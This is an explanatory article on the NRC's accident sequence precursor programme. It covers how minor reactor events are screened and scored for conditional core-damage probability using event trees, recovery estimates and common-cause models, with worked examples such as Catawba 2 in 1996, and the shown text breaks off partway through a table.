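# Accident sequence precursor analysis: estimating reactor core-damage risk from minor events

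## Reactor risk models and the origin of the precursor programme

Accident sequence precursor analysis is a method for estimating how close an operating nuclear reactor came to a serious accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has used it since 1979. Its analysts study faults and mishaps that mostly did no harm, such as a failed pump or a lost power line, and calculate how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is high enough. Reyes (2004), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, describes the aim as finding and ranking the events most likely to have led to severe core damage "if additional failures had occurred".

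The calculations in precursor analysis come from models that engineers built in the 1970s to estimate the risk of a meltdown. The programme grew out of an argument over how much to trust those models.

### Why a shut-down reactor still needs cooling

A US power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Its core holds about 100 tons of uranium, packed into metal rods half an inch thick and 12 feet long, which stand in a steel vessel full of water. The water carries away the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine.

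Control rods can stop the splitting of atoms within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. This decay heat starts at a few percent of full power and falls slowly. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, so even 1 percent of full power is 30 megawatts, enough to boil off more than ten litres of water every second. If nothing replaces that water, the water level drops below the tops of the fuel rods and the fuel heats up.

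Core damage means overheating that seriously damages the fuel. Core melt is narrower, since fuel can be seriously damaged without melting. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the fuel's melting point at about 5,000°F and found that only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity from a plant. Reactor safety is therefore largely a matter of keeping water on the core.

Reactors have several systems for cooling the core. In a pressurized water reactor, one of the two types used in the United States, pumps normally feed water to large boilers called steam generators, which draw heat from the reactor's coolant. If this main feedwater stops, auxiliary pumps take over. If the coolant itself leaks away, an emergency system injects more. Diesel generators supply electricity when the grid fails. Most of these systems have duplicates, so core damage normally requires a disturbance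 followed by several failures.

### Event trees and core damage frequency

An initiating event is a disturbance, such as a loss of power from the grid, to which the safety systems must respond. An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating event and branches at each safety function, according to whether that function works or fails. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence, and its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch on the path.

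This small event tree uses invented numbers. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The diesel generators fail to supply power 1 time in 100. If they work, auxiliary feedwater fails 1 time in 1,000, and emergency injection of water then fails 1 time in 10. If they fail, only a steam-driven feedwater pump remains, and it fails 1 time in 20. If it does, the staff have to restore electricity before the fuel overheats, and they are too late 4 times in 10.

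| Diesel generators | Auxiliary feedwater | Last line of defence | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.0989 |
| Work | Fails | Injection works | Safe | 0.000089 |
| Work | Fails | Injection fails | Core damage | 0.0000099 |
| Fail | Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.00095 |
| Fail | Fails | Power returns in time | Safe | 0.00003 |
| Fail | Fails | Power returns too late | Core damage | 0.00002 |

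The frequency in the last row, for instance, is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4. The two core-damage rows add up to about 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000, per reactor-year. This is the initiating event's contribution to the plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts repeat this calculation for every initiating event they can think of and add the results.

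Most of the branch probabilities come from fault trees. To build one, an analyst starts with a system failure and works backwards through the combinations of broken valves, failed pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst then uses failure rates for the individual parts to estimate the probability that the whole system will fail, even if it never has.

The result depends heavily on whether failures are independent. In the example, losing the diesels makes a feedwater failure 50 times more likely, because the electric pumps stop too. An analyst who missed this connection and used 1 in 1,000 throughout would make the figure in the last row 50 times too low. Some connections are easy to see on a wiring diagram, but others, such as a maintenance crew making the same mistake on two identical pumps, are not.

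### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Before the 1970s the government had estimated how bad a reactor accident could be but not how likely one was. A 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, polled experts and called the probability exceedingly low, but conceded that nobody knew its exact value or ever would.

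The Reactor Safety Study, usually known to engineers by its report number, WASH-1400, attempted to calculate that probability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it from 1972 to 1975 with a budget of about four million dollars. The NRC counts it as the first full-scope use of PRA. The team wanted a realistic figure for the public risk from the roughly 100 reactors it expected by 1980, to compare with the risks of fires, dam failures and air crashes. It had to estimate the risk rather than measure it, because US commercial plants had not yet had an accident with a significant release.

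The resulting estimate of core-melt frequency was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (5 × 10⁻⁵), or an average of one melt every 200 years with 100 reactors running. The team estimated that its probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. According to the NRC's later account, thin data made the calculations uncertain, but the executive summary's confident wording about the low probabilities concealed this. Critics attacked the numbers, and in 1977 the agency appointed an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them.

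In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were too narrow. Lewis also said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but that the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty".

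Lewis and colleagues gave an example of how arbitrary a calculated probability can be. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. It calculated a lower bound by treating the rods as independent. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries, so three together fail with probability 10⁻¹². It calculated an upper bound by assuming that in 1 percent of single-rod failures all the other rods would fail too, which gives 10⁻⁶. Its estimate was the geometric mean of the two bounds, 10⁻⁹. Their arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher, and there was no basis in the data for choosing one mean over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred to state only bounds when the data could not support a single number.

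The group also worried about completeness, because an event tree contains only the sequences that somebody thought to draw. Members disagreed about how much this mattered. No newly found sequence had yet doubled or tripled the estimated risk, but some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The group looked for evidence in the operating record. US reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, so if the models had missed a major route to an accident, its early stages might be expected to start appearing. So far the group could see only one possible case, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It therefore recommended that the NRC subject potentially significant sequences and precursors, "as they appear", to the kind of analysis in WASH-1400, with peer review. Precursors were mainly a way to find what the models had left out. In this passage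 the group did not propose the more ambitious step of using them to calculate an accident frequency.

In their report, dated September 1978, Lewis and colleagues also made a complaint that soon looked prescient. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) were important contributors to risk, but the group thought that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this.

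### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off excess pressure, as it should, but then stuck open and let coolant drain out. The auxiliary feedwater pumps started, but someone had left valves on their lines closed, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. They did not realise that the relief valve was open, because the light on their panel showed only that it had received a signal to close. When the emergency pumps began injecting water, the operators saw a high level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the coolant circuit, concluded that the system was too full, and cut the injection back. By the time they shut off the leak, more than two hours into the accident, the top of the core was out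 of the water. About half of the core eventually melted, though the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. Relief valves had already stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland in 1974 and at Davis-Besse in Ohio in September 1977. At Davis-Besse, which had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level also misled the operators into cutting back the injection. The plant was running at about 9 percent power, the operators found the open valve after some 20 minutes, and the core was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same response at higher power could uncover the core, and asked for new instructions to operators. The company had not sent these out by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

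The Davis-Besse event was the kind of precursor the Lewis group had in mind, but nobody had used an event tree to work out what would have happened at full power. The NRC set up a special inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, led by Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the inquiry concluded that the systematic evaluation of operating experience "must be undertaken on an industrywide basis", by both the utilities and the NRC.

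The same NRC document presents the precursor programme as a response to both the Lewis and the Rogovin reports, but the work began more than six months before Rogovin's inquiry reported in January 1980. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, say it began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee on 15 June 1979, under an NRC order dated 7 June, and trace it in part to the Lewis report. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an internal NRC memorandum, also cites the Lewis findings, along with a general need to assess operating experience in a disciplined way. The role of the Three Mile Island accident is less clear. The order came ten weeks after the accident, but according to the preface to the Oak Ridge report, the work started "early in 1979", which could mean before it. Most likely, the idea came from Lewis and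 the accident made it hard to put off.

### Counting partial accidents

Like Rasmussen's team before it, the Oak Ridge team could not reliably estimate the frequency of core-damage accidents by counting them, because they were too rare. Lewis and colleagues put US commercial experience with the largest reactors at about 300 reactor-years, with no core melts. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only frequencies above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. Showing in the same way that the true frequency was no higher than WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years of operation by 100 plants. Three Mile Island raised the count from zero to one, which did little to narrow the estimate.

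Partial accidents are far more common than complete ones. Plants lose grid power, valves stick, and backup pumps turn out to have been broken for weeks. US operators already had to send the NRC a licensee event report on many such faults, so records of them were available. The Oak Ridge team treated the part of an accident that had happened as fact and calculated only the probability of the missing steps.

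In the invented tree above, core damage following a loss of grid power has a frequency of about 1 in 33,000 per reactor-year. Once the plant has lost grid power and the diesels have failed to start, core damage requires only that the steam-driven pump fails and that power comes back too late. The chance of both is 0.05 × 0.4, or 1 in 50. If the diesels had started, the chance of core damage would have been 1 in 10,000. The reactor might escape damage in either case, but the diesel failure makes core damage 200 times more likely.

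Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the first models were two standard sets of event trees, one for each type of US reactor, which accounted only crudely for differences between plants. Each set covered four initiating events: loss of main feedwater, loss of offsite power, a small coolant leak and a steam line break. Events that did not fit these categories had their own trees. Sattison considers this adequate because the team wanted to estimate the combined risk from all US reactors, not the risk from any one of them. Adding up the scores of individual events would give a core damage frequency based partly on experience. Minarick and Kukielka published such a figure in 1982, and it was far higher than the one in WASH-1400.

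## How event reports are selected as precursors

Any accident frequency that analysts estimate from precursor scores depends on which events they score. The selection starts with the licensee event reports that US operators send to the NRC. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 of these reports and ten precursors in 2024.

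### Screening and analysis

The Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory under contract to the NRC, reads the reports from all power reactors except those that concern security. Its reviewers make no risk calculation at this stage. They check each report against a list of criteria that dates from 1988, with later changes, and drop any report that meets none of them. The NRC's 2024 description of the programme gives these main criteria:

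- An unplanned reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) with complications. At a pressurized water reactor, examples are two or more control rods failing to enter the core, a signal to start emergency injection, and auxiliary feedwater equipment being out of service for maintenance.
- A trip that involves a likely starting point for core damage, such as a full or partial loss of grid power, a coolant leak, a ruptured steam generator tube, or loss of the condenser, which turns used steam back into water and carries away its heat.
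- Loss of function in at least one train of a safety system. A train is one of the duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the system's job. Reviewers may leave out a loss that lasted less than one work shift if it looks unimportant.
- An event to which the operator's own risk model gives a score of 1 in a million or more.
- Any other event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage.

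The criterion about reviewers' experience partly addresses the Lewis group's worry about incomplete event trees. A report that fits no known sequence can still go forward if a reviewer finds it alarming. But this depends on the reviewer, and reviewers drop about 85 percent of reports at this stage.

An NRC analyst reviews each of the rest. Often a rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to show that an event falls below the threshold, and sometimes the analyst needs no calculation. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, staff found an air pocket in the piping of a high-pressure injection system in November 2023. A contractor concluded that the system would still have worked, so the analyst ruled the event out. At Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, a diesel generator was unavailable for nine days in July 2024. The plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, allow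 14 days, and analysts do not count an outage shorter than the limit. The analyst also calculated the risk and found that the outage had added only about 1 in 10 million to the probability of core damage.

If an event passes this review, the analyst models it in detail. The analyst starts with the plant's SPAR model, which is the NRC's own standardized PRA model of that plant, and changes it to match what happened. The analyst then estimates whether the operators could have repaired the failed equipment or found another way to do its job. A second analyst and the branch chief check every result, and division managers also review those above the threshold.

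The operator then has 30 days to comment. Operators have access to the SPAR models of their own plants, so they can repeat the calculation. To get credit for a backup system or a recovery step, they must document that it existed at the time and that staff had trained to use it. Under a 2006 procedure, the NRC sent operators only the analyses with scores of 1 in 10,000 or more, but in 2024 it began sending them all. Comments can change the result. Travers (1999), in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, described a 1998 event that analysts rescored after the operator objected. The new score was below the threshold, so the provisional count for the year fell from eleven to ten.

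### Two thresholds

A degraded condition is a fault in safety equipment that exists for a time without any initiating event. Analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) that the fault caused while it lasted. A degraded condition is a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million.

If an initiating event did occur, analysts instead calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the probability of core damage given that the event happened as it did. The threshold is 10⁻⁶ or the plant's own CCDP for an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or condenser heat sink, whichever is greater. This plant-specific value assumes that the safety equipment is otherwise working, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page. When a reactor trips while equipment is degraded, analysts calculate both measures and keep the higher.

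The NRC uses the higher threshold for initiating events to exclude uncomplicated trips, in which all the safety equipment works. These trips usually carry low risk and have not counted as precursors since 1988.

An event at Waterford, a pressurized water reactor in Louisiana, shows how much the selection threshold can matter. On 21 March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire also damaged a second transformer that should have brought in grid power for one of the plant's two trains, so a diesel generator had to supply that train's safety equipment. Meanwhile the feedwater valves had dropped out of automatic control, and too much water flowed into the steam generators. This cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure until the emergency injection signal came on. The pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water, and the fire brigade put the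 fire out in 41 minutes.

The injection signal was enough for the report to pass the first screening. The analyst then calculated a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 170,000. This is six times the general threshold, but the event was not a precursor because Waterford's CCDP for an unrecoverable loss of feedwater and condenser heat sink is three times higher, at 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

Four months later South Texas 1 lost grid power and tripped. That event scored 4 × 10⁻⁶, less than the Waterford fire, but unlike the fire it counted as a precursor because South Texas 1 has a lower threshold. A degraded condition at Waterford would also have counted with a score of 6 × 10⁻⁶. An awkward side effect of the rule is that a plant that handles a loss of feedwater poorly has a higher threshold, so more of its trips go uncounted.

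The NRC calls a precursor important if it scores 10⁻⁴ or more and significant if it scores 10⁻³ or more. It reports significant precursors to Congress.

### From 165 reports to ten precursors

Hunter's figures for 2024 show how many reports dropped out at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Licensee event reports | 165 |
| Reports dropped in the first screening | 141 |
| Reports that went to an analyst | 24 |
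| Reports that analysts ruled out | 16 |
| Reports that yielded precursors | 8 |
| Precursors from those reports | 9 |
| Precursors with no event report | 1 |
| All precursors | 10 |

Eight reports produced nine precursors because the programme counts each affected reactor separately, and a broken diesel generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania affected two reactors. The precursor with no report was also a diesel generator failure, at Waterford in October 2024, and was added to the list through an NRC inspection.

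Not all of the 16 reports that analysts ruled out described harmless events. Six came from South Texas. Analysts studied one separately and scored it below the threshold. They will cover the other five, which mostly concerned failures in the chilled-water system, in the same study as a faulty relief valve there, because the failures overlapped in time. That study has a provisional score of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and counts as one of the ten precursors.

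### Colours in place of numbers

Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were based on inspection findings. NRC inspectors look for performance deficiencies, which are cases where the operator failed to do something it should have done. The agency then uses its Significance Determination Process to give each deficiency a colour rating for how much it added to the risk of core damage.

| Colour | Safety significance | ΔCDP |
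|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| White | Low to moderate | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ |
| Yellow | Substantial | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | High | 10⁻⁴ or more |

The White range starts exactly at the precursor threshold for degraded conditions. Both programmes use the SPAR models and much the same methods, so since 2006 precursor analysts have been able to adopt the colour as their official result instead of doing a separate analysis. The NRC's instructions forbid this if the reactor tripped, if the inspectors found no performance deficiency, or if other equipment was out of action at the same time and the inspectors did not account for it. The ban evidently has exceptions for trips, since the 2024 list includes a trip at South Texas 2 with a White finding as its only score.

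The shortcut saves work but makes the scores less precise. Seven of the 2024 precursors are scored "White", a band that spans a factor of ten, so their combined added probability could be anywhere from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵. The Waterford diesel failure had only a provisional rating of "greater than Green", and just two of the ten precursors had numerical scores. A Red finding would be even less precise, because that band runs from 1 in 10,000 to certainty. Anyone adding up the scores must first choose a number for each colour or find the underlying calculation.

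Some Green findings have no such calculation, because inspectors can assign the colour by answering a set of screening questions. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, one train of low-pressure injection was out for maintenance on 13 May 2024 when an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled the other, leaving the plant with neither train for four minutes. Inspectors rated the mistake Green from the questions alone, and the precursor analysts accepted their rating. A calculation would probably have given the same result because the outage was so short.

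The inspection score also depends on whether somebody was at fault. A diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, and a provisional finding above Green put both of the plant's reactors on the precursor list. The NRC later decided that no performance deficiency had caused the failure, so there was no final rating to adopt. Because the generator had still been broken, the precursor analysts did their own calculation. They got 1 × 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, and both stayed on the list.

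### Faults that the programme misses

The programme re-examined Sequoyah's diesel because it already knew about the fault. Many faults never lead to an event report. According to the NRC, operators do not usually file one when a single train fails in a system that has several. They do report some single failures, for instance when a plant has run with a broken diesel for longer than its technical specifications allow, as D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan reported in 2024. Waterford's diesel was out of action for 94 days, but the plant filed no event report. The programme would probably have missed the outage if inspectors had not found a deficiency.

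A missing report can also make another event look safer than it was. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it had not been working since the previous test. If the plant's other diesel was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working diesel on those days. Analysts look for such overlaps by reading the plant's other event reports, going back at most a year. If nobody filed a report, they rely on inspection records and on colleagues in the NRC's regional offices. They do not reopen a finished analysis when a later report reveals an overlap, but they consider the overlap if the later report itself passes the first screening.

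Security reports never enter the process, so the precursor record is a poor guide to the risk of sabotage.

The screening has also changed over time. Analysts who reviewed events from the 1970s and 1980s typically dropped a failure of safety equipment if a backup remained. Later experience showed that the loss of a single train can score above 10⁻⁶, and the NRC now thinks that the precursor counts for those decades are probably too low. The undercount could be large, because half of the 2024 precursors came from the failure of one diesel generator at a plant with others (two at Susquehanna and one each at North Anna, FitzPatrick and Waterford), and the old criteria would typically have excluded such faults. Until 1992 analysts also used simplified calculations that may have overstated the risk of some events, but this could not restore events they had already discarded.

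The screening criteria still change in smaller ways. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) did not list a reactor trip with auxiliary feedwater out for maintenance among the complications that qualify a report for further review, but the list included it by 2024. Such a change can increase the number of precursors even if nothing changes at the plants.

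Since 1999, the number of reports filed each year has fallen much more than the number of reactors, which is down about a tenth. Travers reported that the staff expected about 1,500 reports in 1999. Of the first 628, they sent 240 to engineers for review and picked 23 events for detailed analysis. The annual total had fallen to 300 to 400 by the time of the 2020 description, and to 165 in 2024. Better-run plants may explain some of this fall. The reporting rules may also have narrowed, or operators may be interpreting the same rules more narrowly.

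Precursor counts alone cannot separate these explanations. As an invented example, suppose that US plants have 20 faults a year that would score above the threshold, that operators report 60 percent of them, and that reviewers pass on 90 percent of those reports. The programme will find about 11 precursors a year. If the reported share then drops to 45 percent, it will find about 8, a fall of a quarter with no improvement in safety. A statistical test for a trend could not distinguish this drop from a real one. The bias is probably smaller for the worst events, because under any reporting rule a reactor trip with a loss of grid power is harder to overlook than a diesel generator that fails a test.

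Both routes onto the precursor list may soon change. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes proposals that the NRC's staff published in February 2026 to overhaul the Reactor Oversight Process, the inspection system that includes the colour ratings. In September, the agency proposed to update its requirements for reporting nonemergency events at power plants and to reduce routine reporting, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). If the final rule requires fewer event reports, precursor counts could fall as soon as it takes effect. The NRC could estimate the drop in advance by checking how many past precursors came from reports that the new rule would no longer require.

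## How an initiating event is given a core-damage probability

Analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of an initiating event using an event tree like the earlier one for a loss of grid power. They change some of the tree's ordinary probabilities to reflect what happened at the plant.

### The calculation

The analyst works in five steps:

1. Set the probability of the observed initiating event to 1, and of every other initiating event to 0.
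2. Set equipment that failed or was out of service to "failed", which is also a probability of 1.
3. Leave equipment that worked, or that the event never called on, at its ordinary probability of failure.
4. Estimate the chance that the staff would not have repaired the failed equipment, or found another way to do its job, in time.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each sequence that ends in core damage, and add up the results.

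In symbols, CCDP = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ), where the sum covers every core-damage sequence and the p's are the branch probabilities along each one. An observed failure has p = 1, so it doesn't change the product. The formula also leaves out the frequency of the initiating event, because the event has already happened. Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, use a frequency for loss of grid power that averages about 0.03 per reactor-year, but the CCDP for a plant that has lost grid power doesn't include that factor.

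According to the NRC, analysts first calculate the core-damage probability assuming no recovery, then account for what the staff could have done to recover. They also change the model where it does not fit the event. For example, after Diablo Canyon 1 in California lost grid power in 2000, the condenser kept removing heat for a while, so the pressure relief valves were less likely to open than the model assumed. The NRC analyst lowered the probability that they would open to 0.04.

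Many of the highest scores come from station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid and its emergency diesel generators. In an analysis of one grid failure, the NRC gave a probability of 0.48 that offsite power would not return in the short term and 2.3 × 10⁻³ that emergency power would fail, or about 1 in 900 for both. The leading sequence then required a leak from the seals of the pumps that circulate the reactor's coolant, which can happen because a blackout stops the pumps that cool the seals.

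The same pattern appears at North Anna in Virginia, where an earthquake cut off grid power in 2011 while Unit 1's steam-driven feedwater pump was out of service for testing. One sequence made up 85 percent of the NRC's score for the loss of power at that unit. In that sequence, emergency power and auxiliary feedwater fail, and the operators restore neither offsite power nor a diesel generator within an hour.

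### Catawba 2 in February 1996

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-04, Supplement 1* (1996) describes a loss of grid power on 6 February 1996 at Catawba 2, a pressurized water reactor in South Carolina. Two insulated fittings on the conductors between the generator and its transformers shorted to ground at the same time, probably because of moisture and dirt. The reactor tripped, and the plant lost both of its connections to the grid.

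Diesel generator 2A started and supplied one of the two trains of safety equipment. The other train had no power because diesel 2B was out of service for work on its battery charger. The staff had 2B running within three hours. About 5.5 hours into the event, they connected the 2B train to Unit 1, which was still operating, and two hours later they connected the 2A train to Unit 1 as well.

Meanwhile the reactor cooled too fast, partly because steam was escaping through open drain lines, and after eight minutes this triggered emergency injection. Water filled the coolant system completely, and the relief valves opened about 74 times over about six hours. Each time, a valve could have stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island. The same kind of overcooling had occurred in 1993 at McGuire 2, also operated by Duke Power Company. Duke had since modified the drain valves there but not yet at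 Catawba.

An earlier edition of Travers's status report (Callan, 1997) gives the final score as 2.1 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 480. This score was the highest of any 1996 event and made the Catawba event a significant precursor.

The NRC's 2024 list of significant precursors gives a different account, which is probably mistaken. In that account, the reactor was in hot shutdown during a storm and both diesels started, but the output breaker of one failed to close for 2 hours and 25 minutes. The summary line of the same entry lists a diesel as out for maintenance, as does the NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power* (1996), a notice based on the first information from the plant. The notice also reports that the reactor tripped from full power.

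The branch values in the table are illustrative, chosen so that the total matches the published score. Grid power and diesel 2B are treated as lost, so each has a failure probability of 1. Diesel 2A has an ordinary failure probability of 0.05.

| Diesel 2A | Further failures needed for core damage | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails (0.05) | Steam-driven feedwater pump fails (0.05); power returns too late (0.4) | 0.00100 |
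| Fails (0.05) | Steam-driven pump works (0.95), but pump seals leak (0.2); power returns too late (0.1) | 0.00095 |
| Works (0.95) | All auxiliary feedwater fails (0.0005); emergency injection fails (0.1) | 0.00005 |
| | **Total** | **0.0020** |

The probability that power returns too late is lower in the second row because a seal leak usually takes hours to uncover the core, while a loss of all feedwater may uncover it in little more than an hour. Blackout accounts for almost all of the total. The NRC and Duke each assessed the event's risk and also found that blackout sequences dominated.

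Most losses of grid power score far lower. The NRC gave 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the loss at Waterford during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, close to the score for South Texas 1 in 2024. Differences between plants and models explain part of the gap, but the unavailable diesel generator at Catawba matters a great deal. NRC staff observed in *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, which covers events up to 2013, that a loss of grid power is not usually an important precursor unless other safety equipment fails or is out of service at the same time.

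### Why a success does not count as certain

Diesel 2A worked, but the calculation still includes a 1 in 20 chance that it fails. Analysts have to do something like this because in every precursor enough equipment worked to save the core. If they treated every observed success as certain, each core-damage sequence would include a probability of zero, and every event short of an actual accident would score zero. Treating only diesel 2A's success as certain would remove the two blackout rows and cut the score by a factor of 40, to 0.00005.

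The score therefore estimates how often the core would be damaged if a plant were in this situation many times, with the same equipment broken. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents, 1986* justifies this approach on the grounds that safety systems, though redundant and built to high standards, still have some probability of failing when a plant needs them. In 2020, a windstorm cut off the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa from the grid for about 25 hours, and one of its diesel generators ran without trouble throughout. The most likely route to core damage in the NRC analysis still began with the failure of both generators.

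The advantage is that luck does not affect the score. Two plants with the same faults get the same score, even if one plant's remaining diesel was close to breaking down.

Analysts discard evidence when they use this method. Diesel 2A ran for more than seven hours, so it had none of the hidden faults that would have stopped it from starting, but analysts still give it its ordinary failure probability, which includes those faults. Observed failures raise the score but observed successes do not lower it, so the average score over many events will be higher than the real share of such events that end in core damage.

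Some equipment is hard to classify as failed or working. Diesel generator 2B, for example, was unavailable at the start but running three hours later. The analyst models such equipment as failed and then includes the chance that it is restored, so the core-damage probability depends heavily on the recovery estimate.

### How much depends on recovery

The illustrative Catawba score would be 0.012, six times as high, with no credit for restoring power. The score also depends on the probability that operators fail to recover a diesel, which can range from 0.08 to 0.8 in the generic reactor models that Ayoub and colleagues built for scoring precursors. Varying the 0.4 in the first row of the table over that range, with all else unchanged, gives totals from 0.0012 to 0.0030.

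Analysts can use records of past outages to estimate how long it takes to restore offsite power. Idaho National Laboratory does this with US data for 1997 to 2022, grouping outages by whether they were caused by the plant, the switchyard, the grid or bad weather. These statistics are less helpful when recovery depends on an unusual feature of one plant.

Catawba had two such features. The staff could draw power from Unit 1 through crossties, and they could use a safe shutdown facility, a separate installation for keeping the reactor cool if the main systems fail. The crossties were particularly important because restoring one main transformer took a day and a half and restoring the other took four and a half days. Without the crossties, the diesels would have had to run for much longer and would have been more likely to break down. The NRC warned that the same event could score above 10⁻³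 at a plant with neither feature. Catawba's final score was twice that even though it had both, so the precursor analysts must have given these features less credit than the warning implies, or made more pessimistic assumptions elsewhere.

Human performance is harder to quantify. In January 2012, Byron 2 in Illinois lost one of the three phases of its offsite power supply. The diesel generators did not take over automatically, so the operators had to work out what was wrong and establish emergency power themselves. The NRC gave the event a core-damage probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and considered the main issue to be whether operators would recognise the problem. The Byron crew did, but one success is weak evidence of how often other crews would.

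The NRC also reviewed seven important precursors from 2010 to 2012. Five involved a reactor trip, and in four of those the failures were recoverable and the operators recovered from them. The analysts lowered the core-damage probabilities to reflect the chance of recovery. As with equipment that had worked, they treated recovery as likely but not certain.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause, such as bad fuel or a repeated maintenance error, disables several redundant parts. A simple way to model it is to assume that a fixed share of each diesel's failures, written β, also disables the other diesel. If one diesel fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is about:

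βQ + (1 − β)²Q²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both diesels, and the second is the probability that both fail independently. With Q at 0.05 and no shared causes, both diesels fail 1 time in 400. Ayoub and colleagues let β range from 2 to 20 percent, which raises the probability to about 1 in 300 at 2 percent and 1 in 86 at 20 percent. Shared causes make a larger relative difference as equipment gets more reliable. If Q is 0.01, two independent diesels fail together 1 time in 10,000, but with β at 20 percent, both fail about 1 time in 480. Adding a third or fourth diesel would not help much if the same cause could disable them all.

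Because diesels can fail from a common cause, the failure of one also raises the estimated probability that the other will fail. Dividing the formula by Q gives β + (1 − β)²Q, the probability that one diesel fails given that the other has failed. In the Catawba table, diesel 2B was out for maintenance, which by itself does not suggest that 2A will fail, so 2A's failure probability is 0.05. If 2B had instead failed when called on, 2A's failure probability would rise to 0.068 with β at 2 percent and 0.23 with β at 20 percent. The total score would rise from 0.0020 to 0.0027 or 0.0091, respectively.

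The conflict between the accounts of Catawba could therefore change the score. If one diesel's breaker failed to close because of a defect, the other diesel's breaker might share it. The maintenance account also leaves some doubt, because the NRC described the work as scheduled in its first notice and as unplanned in its later one. If a fault in 2B's battery charger forced the repair, the analyst would have to ask whether 2A's charger had the same fault.

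Ayoub and colleagues also include causes that disable different systems at once, such as a poor safety culture that leads to neglect of both pumps and diesels. They estimate that these causes account for 0.02 to 2 percent of failures and say that risk models typically leave them out. Even a small share can matter, because the models mostly treat failures of different systems as independent.

### From generic trees to plant models

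For its 1982 report, the Oak Ridge team calculated the failure probabilities in its standard event trees from the event reports. According to Sattison, the team divided the number of observed failures by the estimated number of times the equipment had been called on, in tests and in real events.

Operators objected. According to Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in the second Oak Ridge report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1980–1981*, they argued that the standard trees overlooked features of particular plants that would have made some events less serious. The models then became more specific in stages, which Sattison describes:

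| Events analysed | Models |
|---|---|
| 1969–1981 | One set of standard trees for each of the two reactor types |
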